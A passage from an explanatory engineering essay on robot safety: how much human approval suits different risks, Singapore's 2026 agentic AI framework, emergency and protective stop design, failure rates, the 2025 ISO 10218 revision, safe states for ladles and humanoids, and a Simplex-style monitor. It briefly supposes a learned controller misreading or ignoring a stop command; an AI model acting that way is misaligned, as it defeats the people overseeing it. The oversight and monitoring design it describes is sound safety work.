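The second premise is hard to dispute, and the risk graph relies on it too. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. Exercise reduces the risk of heart disease, and a patient at greater risk needs more done to reduce it, but adding a drug may be better than adding more exercise. The argument also needs the claims that more involvement reduces risk further and that no other measure would work better. ISO 12100 gives a general reason to doubt the claim about other measures, since it puts changes to the machine and technical safeguards ahead of instructions to people.

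The first premise is also questionable. Suppose an arm moving at two metres per second is half a metre from someone's head. It will reach them in a quarter of a second, about as long as a person needs to begin reacting, so even a supervisor who watches the arm constantly would be too late. Approving the movement in advance wouldn't help either if the person at risk walked in afterwards.

Human approval can also fail when there are too many actions to review. A robot arm that makes ten picks a minute makes 4,800 in an eight-hour shift. If a worker has to approve each pick and one in a thousand is dangerous, the worker has six seconds to judge each pick and about five dangerous ones to catch per shift. They will probably start pressing "confirm" out of habit. A second approver wouldn't necessarily help, since each might rely on the other.

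More human involvement is most clearly the wrong response to higher risk where a person has to enter the danger zone to be involved. Most of the deaths Layne counted happened during maintenance. Suppose an employer worries about a fast, heavy arm and tells a worker to go in every ten minutes to check its grip. The checks raise the worker's exposure from F1 to F2, which makes the cell more dangerous, so the gate's stop function must now meet performance level e instead of d.

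These cases only partly refute the argument. Let R be the risk from the robot's errors, c the share of that risk that a person removes by catching errors in time, and E the extra risk from involving the person. Involvement is worthwhile if cR is greater than E. If c and E stay the same, a larger R strengthens the case for involvement, as the argument claims.

But c and E rarely stay the same. A faster arm does more damage, which raises R, and leaves less time to react, which lowers c. For example, suppose a slow job carries 1 unit of risk and a fast job carries 10. A person might catch half the risk in the slow job but only 2% in the fast one, and would then remove 0.5 units from the slow job and only 0.2 from the fast one. The higher risk would justify more protection in the fast job, but very little of that protection should come from the person.

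Safeguards deal only with hazards that the designer foresaw. A person may notice others, such as a cracked gripper, an oil leak or a visitor's child in the corridor. This is a good reason to have competent people nearby who can stop the robot. It is a much weaker reason to make them approve every movement, because someone who spends the day reading confirmation boxes has less attention left for unexpected hazards.

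### Which errors a person can catch

A better rule is to set the level of involvement by which errors a person can catch in time. A person can catch a given kind of error only if they can see it, recognise it as wrong and correct it before it does harm, without moving into danger. Risk still determines how much protection the task needs, but not how much of it a person can provide.

The appropriate level of human involvement usually differs within a single job. If production software sends a robot the order for the wrong product, a worker who knows the product has several minutes to notice. If a camera system wrongly detects how a casting lies in the bin, the worker may have a few seconds. If the arm swings towards a colleague, the worker has almost no time to react, so the safety controller has to stop the arm. The same robot could therefore have a person in the loop for its orders, over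 the loop for its grasps and out of the loop for its protective stops.

The World Economic Forum's guide recommends keeping a human in the loop where human judgement can significantly improve the decision, as in pricing bids for commodities worth millions of dollars. It recommends leaving humans out of the loop where a model makes thousands or millions of tiny decisions, such as forecasts of spare parts for an airline. Between the two, software can refer a case to a person when its statistical confidence falls below a threshold. A bin-picking arm could do this with castings it can't identify clearly. The worker would then examine far fewer cases, but would never see the errors the model made with high confidence.

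Applying the rule requires knowledge that few employers have. Accident records don't show how often people catch a robot's errors, so an employer would have to find out by testing, perhaps by inserting harmless mistakes into the plans that a worker approves. Without such a test, an employer can easily assume that people catch every error they are responsible for catching. The rule also works badly for errors that nobody has thought of, so an override remains useful even where a person can catch very few of the known ones.

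### Singapore's 2026 framework

Singapore's guidance has moved some way in this direction. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. It builds on the 2020 framework but covers AI agents, which are software systems that plan and carry out several steps, such as changing a database or making a payment, to reach a goal. It mentions that agents can control devices, but its cases come from offices, not factories.

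IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of agents becomes impractical at scale. Agents can act too fast for anyone to prevent harm, and constant approval requests can cause alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. IMDA therefore recommends human approval at selected checkpoints, including before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible (such as permanently deleting data) or unusual (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median).

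IMDA advises organisations to consider deterministic safeguards, especially for higher-risk actions. These safeguards use fixed system logic instead of relying on instructions to the model. If an agent must not use a tool, the organisation should block the tool rather than only telling the agent not to use it. Where a limit is less reliable, the organisation should add monitoring or human review to catch its failures. Human review therefore makes up for weak limits, whereas under the natural extension of the 2020 matrix it is the main response to risk.

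The advice applies well to robots. A learned model may not follow an instruction to move slowly near people, but a speed cap in the safety controller enforces a limit. The framework includes a similar case study of Terminal 3, a data privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action and blocks any outside those limits. The director makes these decisions early, when there is time to think, and control doesn't depend on anyone watching the payments go out.

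Dayos, an automation company, assigned each type of internal IT request to a risk tier based on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles the lowest tier, 60% of requests, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. In the middle tier, 30% of requests, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and updates to live systems.

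At Dayos, human involvement rises with risk, and people do all the work at the highest level. This is sensible for security changes, which can wait until an engineer has time and don't put the engineer in physical danger. It may be the wrong choice for a dangerous physical task, because the person who takes over is exposed to the hazard. The case study is Dayos's description of its own system, and it doesn't report how often the engineers caught a bad fix.

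IMDA also suggests ways to check whether oversight still works. If people almost never reject or change an agent's actions, or respond very quickly, they may be approving without looking. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent is very good. IMDA advises that the system deny an action by default if it can't reach a supervisor. This works for a payment agent, which can simply not pay, but it may not be enough for a robot that is already carrying something when it loses contact with its supervisor.

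### Four tasks in one plant

Suppose one plant uses robots for four tasks. The table applies the natural extension of the matrix, without the footnote's extra factors, and then the risk graph to one safety function in each task. The required levels are illustrative, and a real designer would first check whether ISO 10218 sets them.

| Task | Matrix alone | Safety function | Risk graph | Where a person can help most |
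|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced palletising | Severe, unlikely: over the loop | Stop when the gate opens | S2, F1, P2: d | Confirming that the cell is empty before restart |
| Shared assembly | Slight, likely: out of the loop | Limit the arm's force | S2, F2, P2: e | Stopping the arm if it traps someone |
| Mobile arm in a busy aisle | Severe, likely: in the loop | Stop when a scanner detects a person | S2, F2, P2: e | Choosing routes and operating hours |
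| Handling molten metal | Severe, unlikely: over the loop | Keep the gate locked while the ladle is full | S2, F1, P2: d | Checking the mould before each pour |

In the palletising cell, a fast arm stacks boxes behind a fence. Workers go in about four times a shift to clear jams, for three minutes each time, so exposure is F1. The two methods agree fairly well. Under both, the hazard is severe but people seldom meet it, and nobody has to approve each box.

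This agreement depends on counting the fence when placing the task in the matrix, and PDPC doesn't specify whether to count it. Without the fence, harm would be likely, and the matrix would put a person in the loop. At eight boxes a minute, that person would have to approve 3,840 boxes in a shift. ISO 12100 avoids this confusion because the designer starts without safeguards and then adds them one at a time.

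The matrix also doesn't help with the most dangerous moment, the restart after a jam. For this restart, machinery designers use a manual reset, in which someone confirms that the area behind the safeguard is clear. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 adds a rule on remote access. DGUV explains that, by default, designers must limit this access so that nobody inside the danger zone can be harmed because a remote user didn't notice them.

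The matrix alone is most misleading for shared assembly. The arm passes parts to a worker all day, and the control system limits its force so that a collision would cause only a bruise. Because the harm is slight, the task falls in one of the mildest cells, which suggests leaving people out of the loop. But the harm is slight only because the force limit works. The risk graph requires the designer to assess the hazard without that limit, when the arm could break the worker's wrist. The force limit therefore needs level e, or level d if the designer can document that a hazardous movement is unlikely. Under PDPC's definition, human-out-of-the-loop would also mean that the worker couldn't stop an arm that had trapped their hand. Paragraph 3.18 would correct this, but only if the employer recognises the system as safety-critical despite the mild score.

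Both methods give the mobile arm their highest result, but they lead to very different measures. The robot travels along an aisle that people cross throughout the day, and tall racking hides it until it is close, which is enough to justify P2. Under the matrix, severe and likely harm requires a person in the loop, perhaps an operator who approves each stretch of the route on a camera. The operator could reasonably approve a clear aisle, only for someone to step out one metre ahead of the robot two seconds later. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would reach them in two-thirds of a second, so the approval would not protect them.

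The operator could help more by keeping the robot out of the aisle during shift changes, or by choosing a wider aisle. PDPC's footnote describes a human in the loop as impractical for driverless vehicles, which would be a reason for the employer to avoid step-by-step approval. The footnote offers no alternative, but the risk graph provides one by setting how reliable the scanner, safety controller and brakes need to be when they act together.

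Approval works best for pouring molten metal. An arm ladles aluminium from a furnace into a mould only once every four minutes, so a worker behind a shield has time to check on a screen that the mould is closed, empty and undamaged before approving each pour. Nobody can reverse a pour, so the irreversibility factor in PDPC's footnote rightly moves the task from human-over-the-loop to human-in-the-loop.

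The risk graph grades safety functions that someone has already specified, so it would not lead a designer to this check. The gate lock gets level d, but a pour into a cracked mould gets no grade unless the risk assessment has identified that hazard. A sensor could confirm more consistently than a worker that the mould is closed, and the designer should make it block the pour if the mould is open. The worker is more useful for spotting a crack, which the sensor may miss. But once the metal is flowing, involving the worker more could mean bringing them out from behind the shield.

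## What makes a stop function dependable

Designers use the risk graph to determine how reliable a stop function must be, then have to build one that reaches that level. A stop that worked at installation can fail years later because a contact has welded shut or because the nearest button belongs to a different machine. Machinery standards address each of these failures separately.

### Normal, protective and emergency stops

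An operator uses a normal stop to end ordinary work, for example at the end of a shift. A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for example when a worker walks through a light curtain. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to avert or reduce harm.

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the standard for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and designers may not use it as a substitute for safeguards. The standard also requires that nobody have to consider the consequences before pressing the button. The designer therefore has to consider them in advance, which is difficult for machines that are dangerous when stopped.

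The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 made the normal stop a safety function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, it should stop the robot safely, for instance without dropping the load, and is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If workers use the emergency stop to end every shift, colleagues may stop treating it as a sign of danger.

Robot controllers separate protective stops from emergency stops in hardware. ABB's IRC5, for example, has separate safety inputs for the two, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from its manual on ManualsLib. Some of the protective inputs act only in automatic mode, because a technician programming the arm may need to be inside the safeguarded area.

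### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the motors' power.

- **Category 0** removes the power at once. Brakes and friction bring the arm to rest, and nothing controls its path.
- **Category 1** slows the arm under control and removes the power once it has stopped.
- **Category 2** slows the arm under control and leaves the power on.

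Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop may use category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, but not category 2. *Stop Category* by wenglor also rules out category 2 for any shutdown in the event of danger. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the arm stays still only as long as the control system works, and a fault or a new command could move it. Monitored standstill also leaves the power on, but a safety function checks that the arm isn't moving.

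A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the drives braking correctly, but a fast, heavy arm may swing off its path. A category 1 stop usually keeps the arm on its path and puts less stress on the machine. Its weakness is the controlled braking phase, which *Definitions*, part of Schneider Electric's drive documentation, describes as "not safety-relevant". The dependable part is the removal of power at the end.

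Suppose a timer removes the power after half a second, and a fault makes the drives ignore the braking command. An arm moving at two metres per second would travel one metre before losing power, then keep moving until its brakes stopped it. Some drives reduce this risk by cutting the power early if they detect that the arm isn't slowing fast enough.

### One press of the button

Suppose a worker sees a palletising arm about to crush a colleague and presses the emergency stop. In a typical two-channel design, the following happens:

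1. The button forces apart two electrical contacts that normally carry current. The plunger pushes them open mechanically, so the stop doesn't depend on a spring to separate contacts that have stuck together.
2. The current stops in two separate circuits, or channels, that run to the safety controller.
3. The safety controller compares the channels. If either has lost its current, it starts the stop. If only one has, it also reports a fault and blocks a restart until someone repairs it.
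4. For a category 1 stop, the safety controller tells the drives to brake and starts a timer. For category 0, it goes straight to the next step.
5. The safety controller switches off two signals that the drives need in order to power the motors, and the drives stop supplying current.
6. The brakes clamp the joints. Springs close them and electric current holds them open, so they engage when the power goes.
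7. The button stays down, and the robot stays stopped until someone releases it.

A stop function is more dependable if the robot stops whenever it loses the signal from its stop button. Pressing the button interrupts the signal, and so does a cut cable or a dead power supply. If pressing the button sent a signal instead, a broken cable would disable the button, and workers might not find out until they needed it.

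Two channels can still fail together if an integrator connects them carelessly. If a forklift crushes the cable and joins the two wires, a faulty contact in one channel may go unnoticed because current reaches that channel from the other. According to the documentation for PLCnext, an automation platform, the platform's emergency-stop software block does not monitor for this kind of cross-circuit. The integrator has to add that check elsewhere in the safety controller.

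### The failure each requirement prevents

The emergency stop must take priority over every other function, in every operating mode. Otherwise the task program could keep the arm moving, or the button could work in automatic mode but not in manual. Under ISO 13850, however, the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. A magnetic clamp, for instance, may have to stay on so that it doesn't drop a steel plate.

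A dependable stop function is independent of the software it overrides, so that one fault cannot cause both the dangerous movement and the failure to stop it. If the robot controller crashes while the arm is moving, a stop button that relies on the same program to read it will not work. The safety controller avoids this by reading the button itself and cutting power through its own outputs.

Independence would be harder to judge if the safety controller used a learned model too, for example to recognise people in camera images. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI. A designer can follow the section's rules for specifying, reviewing and testing software, but they include no method for showing that a model will recognise people who were not in its training data.

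Redundancy prevents a single broken part from disabling the stop. ISO 13849-1 classifies architectures into categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are unrelated to the stop categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the function, though category 1 requires well-tried components. Category 2 adds automatic tests to a single channel. In category 3, no single fault may disable the function. In category 4, the function must also keep working despite a build-up of undetected faults.

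If one of a stop function's two channels fails and nobody notices, the robot runs on the other channel, perhaps for years, and the next fault disables the stop. Detecting faults prevents this. In category 2, the tests must detect at least 60% of dangerous faults in each part of the channel. They must also run at least 100 times as often as the function is needed, or run when it is needed, in time to prevent the hazard. Category 4 requires 99% detection.

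Latching keeps the robot stopped after the worker lets go of the button. Without it, a worker who pressed the button and ran to help a colleague could find the arm moving again. ISO 13850 requires that, while the stop is active, no start command from any computer affects the stopped operations.

The reset must be a deliberate act that only permits a restart. Someone must then give a separate command to start the robot. This protects a person who is still in the cell when a colleague outside twists the button free. *Manual reset function*, a post on a forum for control engineers, quotes a similar rule in ISO 13849-1 for stops triggered by a safeguard. The manual reset must have its own device and work only if all safety functions and safeguards are operative.

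The 2023 edition also covers the common trick of wedging the reset button down to avoid resetting the system repeatedly. A controller that checked only whether the button was down would then reset itself after every stop. DGUV explains that the controller must instead detect a change in the signal, so each reset takes a fresh press or release.

The protection an emergency stop provides depends partly on whether a person can reach the button and how much machinery it stops. ISO 13850 calls the machinery a button stops its span of control. By default this is the whole machine, but a designer may divide a long production line into sections if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Workers must then be able to tell which button stops which section. Otherwise someone could press the nearest button and stop the conveyor but leave the robot running.

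Pressing the stop button on a wired pendant breaks a circuit, but a wireless pendant relies on a signal that can be lost, for example when the pendant is out of range. It therefore has to send a message continually to show that the link works and nobody has pressed the button. If the messages stop for longer than a set time, the safety controller stops the robot.

That time is a compromise. With a limit of half a second, a mobile robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel 75 centimetres before the stop began, but a much shorter limit would let ordinary radio interference stop production repeatedly and tempt someone to disable the check. ISO's *Robotics*, Part 1 of the 2025 robot standard, incorporates IEC 62745, a separate standard for cableless controls, into its requirements. A pendant with a flat battery is also a problem, because its red button still looks as if it works.

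### When "stop" is only a request

Suppose a supervisor taps "stop" in an app, or says "stop" to a robot that takes spoken instructions. The message crosses the plant network to the planning software, which cancels the current task and sends new targets to the robot controller. The controller then slows the arm. This usually works well, and the robot may put down its load before stopping.

A stop instruction sent to the planning software works only if the software receives it, interprets it correctly and carries it out. The instruction has no effect if the software has crashed, and it arrives late if the network is busy. A learned model may misinterpret the instruction or continue to what it treats as the end of the task. Even if the robot does stop, the next instruction can start it again.

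A stop function has to override the robot's current commands, whatever the planning software is doing. An integrator can test this by freezing the planning software while the robot is moving slowly in an empty cell, then using the stop. If the robot keeps moving, the stop relies on the planning software to carry it out.

A category 1 stop uses both. It commands the drives to brake, then removes power whether or not they have braked. The supervisor's app could be made safer on the same principle if it also sent its stop command to the safety controller. The tablet and its wireless link would then be part of the safety function and would have to meet its requirements, which few consumer tablets could.

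*Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, by Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN), describes the final drafts of the robot standard. The drafts require an emergency stop on any portable control station that can start motion, even a smartphone, but not on a device that only displays information. A supervisor whose tablet only displays information may therefore have no override within reach, even if the employer calls the arrangement human-over-the-loop.

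### Failure rates

A performance level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the safety function from working when needed, so a fault that stops the robot unnecessarily doesn't count. The rates below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the last column converts them for a machine that runs 4,000 hours a year (two eight-hour shifts on 250 days).

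| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years per failure at 4,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 to 25 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 25 to 83 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 83 to 250 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 250 to 2,500 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 to 25,000 |

No stop button lasts 2,500 years. These are averages over many machines, each replaced before it wears out.

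The dangerous failure rate of a stop function is the sum of the rates of its parts, because the function fails if any part fails. Suppose the button and its wiring contribute 1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the safety controller another 1 × 10⁻⁷, and the drives and brakes 3 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is performance level d. At 4,000 operating hours a year, that is an average of one dangerous failure every 500 years.

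At that rate, a company with 500 safety functions should expect an average of one dangerous failure a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. A large car plant could easily have 500 safety functions, since each robot cell may have several.

A simple model also shows how much a second channel helps. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ an hour, so one channel alone would only reach level a. If the channels fail independently and a test every T hours finds every fault, both will be broken at once at a rate of about λ²T. This rate is 4 × 10⁻⁷ an hour with one test a year (T = 4,000) and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour with a test every shift (T = 8).

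The second figure is too optimistic, because some causes, such as heat or a flooded cabinet, disable both channels together. If one failure in fifty disabled both channels, the failure rate from shared causes would be 2 × 10⁻⁷, about 250 times the rate from independent failures, and more frequent tests would hardly reduce it. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires designers of redundant systems to take separate measures against common-cause failures, such as keeping the two channels' cables apart.

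### What the rates assume

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, so a working part is as likely to fail in its first week as in any week of its tenth year. Real parts often fail early because of manufacturing defects or late because of wear. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft technical report, offers more flexible formulas for one- and two-channel systems, but these are based on Markov models that also use constant rates. In its description of the draft, ISO tells users to check that this assumption suits their system.

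The rates also cover only random hardware failures. If an integrator connects the gate switch to the wrong input, opening the gate will never stop the robot, but the switch's failure rate won't reflect this. Nor will it reflect software errors. Such systematic failures can also affect many machines at once. A company with 500 copies of the same faulty program might have no failures for ten years and then hundreds in one week, instead of one a year. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires a functional safety plan to prevent such errors, which makes them less likely but doesn't quantify the remaining risk.

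The standard also assumes that the machine needs the safety function more than once a year. A busy gate switch easily meets this condition, but an emergency-stop button may not, and a fault in it can go unnoticed until someone needs it. Testing the button regularly by pressing it is therefore important, particularly if the system can't test the contacts itself.

A dangerous failure can injure someone only if a person needs the protection before the fault is found. If a light curtain fails overnight and a maintenance check finds the fault in the morning, nobody is hurt. But if workers walk through the curtain twenty times a shift, one of them will probably walk towards a moving arm before anyone knows the curtain has failed.

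IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023) criticises two parts of the 2023 edition. One concerns electromagnetic interference, for example from a welding gun, which could disrupt both channels at once. One way designers may show that their system can withstand this interference relies on a scoring method developed at DGUV, for which IEEE found no peer-reviewed publications or trial data. The method may be sound, but outsiders can't check it.

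The other criticism is that designers can assign a performance level without failure data. According to DGUV, they can do this only for subsystems with mechanical, hydraulic or pneumatic parts, and only if the standard's usual estimates aren't available. For the logic part, the designer may then assume that each channel lasts an average of ten years before a dangerous failure, or 30 years in category 1, and can claim level c at most. These restrictions limit the possible error, but a level obtained this way is partly an assumption and deserves less trust than one based on failure records.

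### Manual mode and the enabling switch

A technician who programs a robot from inside the fence loses some of the usual protection, because opening the gate no longer stops the arm. Robots therefore need at least two operating modes. In automatic mode, the robot runs its program and the safeguards keep people out. In manual mode, the arm moves slowly and only while the technician holds an enabling switch.

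The reduced speed may not exceed 250 millimetres per second, and the function that limits it must meet level d by default. At that speed, the arm moves about six centimetres before a person begins to react.

The enabling switch has three positions. The arm can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if they release the switch or squeeze it fully. A person who is hit or frightened may let go or clench their hand, and nobody can predict which. A switch with only two positions would keep the arm moving if the hand clenched. The technician doesn't have to find a button or decide to press it, so the switch can work even when they have no time to think.

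A three-position enabling switch might have saved Kenji Urada, who accidentally set an arm moving in manual mode. But it gives no protection if someone ties it in the middle position because holding it all day is tiring. ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat safety functions, so an enabling switch that hurts the hand is a design fault.

KAN also states that only one control station, including any remote station, may be active at a time, so that nobody in an office can start the arm while a technician is beside it. It classes activating an operating mode as a safety function, but not selecting one.

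Accounts differ on whether a technician may still run the robot at high speed in manual mode to watch a process. KAN reports that drafts of the standard no longer permitted high-speed manual operation with some of the safeguards off. ANSI's sales page for the published standard, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, still lists a manual high-speed mode. The page may repeat the old edition, but a designer should check the standard before relying on either account.

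### What the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 changed

Nelson Shea explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the 2011 edition of the standard required "just a few safety functions", while the new one requires more than 20. She led the working group that revised the standard and works for Universal Robots, a manufacturer. Many of the new requirements were already implied in the old text, but she says every manufacturer still has gaps to close. Some of the functions are optional, and others apply only if the robot has a certain feature.

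The old edition generally required all safety functions to meet reliability level d with a category 3 architecture. Part 2 of the new edition, which covers complete cells, gives each function its own default level, which a designer may change after a more detailed risk assessment. According to IBF Solutions, the default is level d for a protective stop and level c for an emergency stop.

The automatic stop thus has to be more reliable than the one a person triggers. At the highest failure rates the two levels allow, the emergency stop could fail three times as often. This difference makes sense if the emergency stop is a backup, as ISO 13850 requires. It makes much less sense if an employer relies on a supervisor with a button as the main protection, because the supervisor's only means of stopping the robot could be less reliable than the safeguard it replaces.

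Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. *New standards for industrial robots* (2025), by Ferraro, Freda and Pera of Inail, Italy's workplace accident insurer, describes the criteria for Class I. The arm's moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms, its maximum speed is 250 millimetres per second, and it can exert at most 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. The arm must be physically incapable of exceeding any of these limits. Restricting a stronger or faster arm through software isn't enough, because the software could fail. All other industrial robots are Class II, and IBF Solutions expects the vast majority to fall into this class.

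The safety functions of a Class I robot need only level b. Those of a Class II robot still need level d, but the manufacturer can now choose between a category 3 architecture and a dangerous-failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. The second option allows a single channel with tests. The stop function in the earlier example has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is within level d but above this limit, so it would need the category 3 architecture.

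The force limit for Class I comes from research at the University of Mainz on when pressure begins to hurt. Fifty newtons is below the pain threshold for every part of the body the researchers tested. The pressure is 100 newtons per square centimetre when that force is spread over half a square centimetre, which is also below the threshold. But the test applies to the bare arm. If an integrator fits a tool with a tip of one square millimetre, the same force produces 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. The weak arm could then injure someone, and its stop function might only meet level b.

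An integrator can't compensate for a less dependable robot just by adding a better gripper. Ferraro and colleagues describe a stop function that combines a robot at level b with a gripper at level c. If the integrator doesn't know the exact failure rates, the combination reaches level b at most. A more demanding task would need an additional safety function outside the robot, or a robot with better components or fault detection.

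The revision also moved most of the rules for collaborative applications into Part 2. These rules limit force and pressure, and distinguish contact that traps a body part from contact that only pushes it away. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the standard. Monitored standstill, one of the four methods that EU-OSHA describes, no longer counts as specifically collaborative because many fenced robots need it too.

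The standard covers an arm on a mobile platform but not the hazards of the platform's movement, and it excludes the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as molten metal. Two of the four tasks compared earlier, those done by the mobile arm and the molten-metal robot, would therefore need other standards as well.

Part 1 does not apply to robots made before its publication in February 2025. CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition, requires national standards bodies to withdraw conflicting standards by March 2027, but this doesn't change machines already in factories. Most of those machines are older than the new edition, so most of the stop functions workers rely on today follow older rules.

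## When stopping is not safe

A stop function can meet every current rule and still leave a robot in a dangerous condition. An override needs a defined safe state, a condition in which the machine presents no unacceptable risk. Standing still without power is usually a safe state for a fenced arm that stacks boxes, but cutting the power to other robots can cause a second accident.

Whether a state is safe also depends on what is around the robot. An arm can stop harmlessly above an empty table, but not above someone's hand. For each phase of the job, the designer therefore has to specify where the machine should end up, how it gets there and what power it needs on the way, and has to know how long that state stays safe. Brakes may hold a load all night, while a vacuum gripper on a small air reserve may hold it for only a few minutes.

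### A pinned person or a heavy load

Suppose a robot arm has pinned a worker's forearm against a steel fixture, and a colleague hits the emergency stop. The arm stops pushing harder, but its brakes hold it in place, so the worker is still trapped.

The next step is to relieve the pressure on the trapped worker. The arm could automatically retrace its path, which is reasonable for a light arm that has only just touched someone. This is riskier if the worker's sleeve has caught in the gripper or a second person is standing behind the arm, and few robots have sensors that could detect either. Someone beside the worker should therefore choose the direction. Many arms have a brake release, which lets a person push a joint by hand without motor power. Releasing the wrong joint can drop the arm onto the worker, so rescuers need to support it first and to have practised. The integrator has to put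 the release within reach and make sure it works while the emergency stop is active.

A gripper that has closed on a hand should open, but one holding a heavy load should stay closed. According to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), ISO/TR 20218-1, a technical report on grippers and other tools, advises that losing power should not make a robot drop its load or move unexpectedly. A gripper held closed by springs meets this advice because it needs air pressure only to open.

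An emergency stop has the same effect whether the gripper is holding an engine block or someone's hand, so the integrator has to decide in advance whether the gripper opens or stays closed. For heavy parts, the best compromise is probably a gripper that stays closed after a stop and has a separate manual release, because a person at the scene can see what it is holding and decide whether to open it.

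### A ladle of molten metal

If an emergency stop freezes an arm halfway through pouring aluminium, the ladle stays tilted and the metal keeps running. The override should first tilt the ladle back and hold it level. The motor that tilts it therefore needs power for another second or two, even if the other motors lose theirs.

The arm also has to brake gently. While it slows at a steady rate a, the metal's surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a ladle 30 centimetres wide, braking at 5 metres per second squared raises the metal at one edge by almost 8 centimetres. Braking at 1 metre per second squared raises it by only 1.5 centimetres, but the arm travels five times as far before it stops. Sloshing can push the metal higher still.

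Holding the ladle level is safe only until the metal begins to solidify. The arm then has to return the metal to the furnace or empty it into a dry container. The integrator and someone who knows the casting process have to decide beforehand which response suits each point on the route, and the safety controller can then select one based on the ladle's position. The operator behind the shield can decide later what to do with the metal. If a person is in the arm's path, the ladle should tilt back while the arm stays in place.

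None of this works in a power cut unless the cell has backup power. It is safer to hang the ladle so that its own weight turns it upright. ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of molten loads, so each cell's risk assessment has to define the safe state.

### A robot that has to balance

A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Prather and Keller, writing for a humanoid study group at the engineering association IEEE, point out that braking every joint and cutting power is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but a humanoid locked in one pose may topple. Current humanoids average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If a rigid, uniform body of that height tips over from standing, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second.

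The override should make a two-legged robot stop walking, put both feet on the ground and lower itself into a crouch or seated position before cutting the power. If the robot can't avoid falling, it should fall away from people. Prather and Keller suggest, as an example, keeping people outside a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended in the direction of travel to account for its current speed. They also mention airbags and overhead gantries.

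A person can decide that a humanoid robot should stop, but the balance controller has to compute where its foot should go in the next half second. The override therefore depends on complex software, which designers of ordinary stop functions try to avoid. For a fixed arm, a timer could remove this dependence by cutting the power whether or not the software has finished stopping the arm, as in a category 1 stop, but doing the same to a humanoid could make it fall. An independent backup controller that can only make the robot crouch would be better, although it would still need working motors, sensors and a battery.

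A robot that moves to prevent a fall may injure a bystander by swinging an arm or stepping sideways into them. Such movements can conflict with most safety standards, which say that "no new hazards shall be introduced during a stop".

### Standards for balancing robots

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. According to BSI, the British standards body, the new standard is needed because ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't apply to industry.

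In June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage before the vote of all national standards bodies. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out molten metal. A separate second part will cover integrating the robots into applications. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade association, told ZDNet Korea (*"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026) that the standard has to address new hazards, including falls after a loss of power. She said more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028.

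The IEEE group's final report, published in September 2025, is a roadmap for future standards (Prather, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*) and sets no requirements. The group is mainly concerned that there is no agreed way to measure how stable a humanoid is or to test whether it can recover. Performance levels don't measure this because they express how often parts fail, and a humanoid can fall with every part working if someone bumps into it or the floor is wet. Prather and Keller recommend tests in which someone pushes the robot, loads it unevenly or makes it fall. They take the car industry as a model because it already analyses hazards that arise without any malfunction.

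Until 2028, companies that put humanoids in factories will have to adapt standards written for other machines. Prather and Keller found only one safety standard that doesn't exclude balancing robots, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, which ANSI lists as reaffirmed in 2026. Its stability tests cover only loads that are too heavy or held too far out. Keeping people away from the robot is currently the most dependable measure, though it defeats much of the purpose of a machine built to work where people do.

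### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Engineers can't completely verify a balance controller or a learned model, but they can verify a small program that supervises it. In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine while a simple monitor tracks the machine's state. If the machine approaches a state from which a trusted backup controller could no longer bring it to safety, the monitor switches control to the backup. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between the two controllers.

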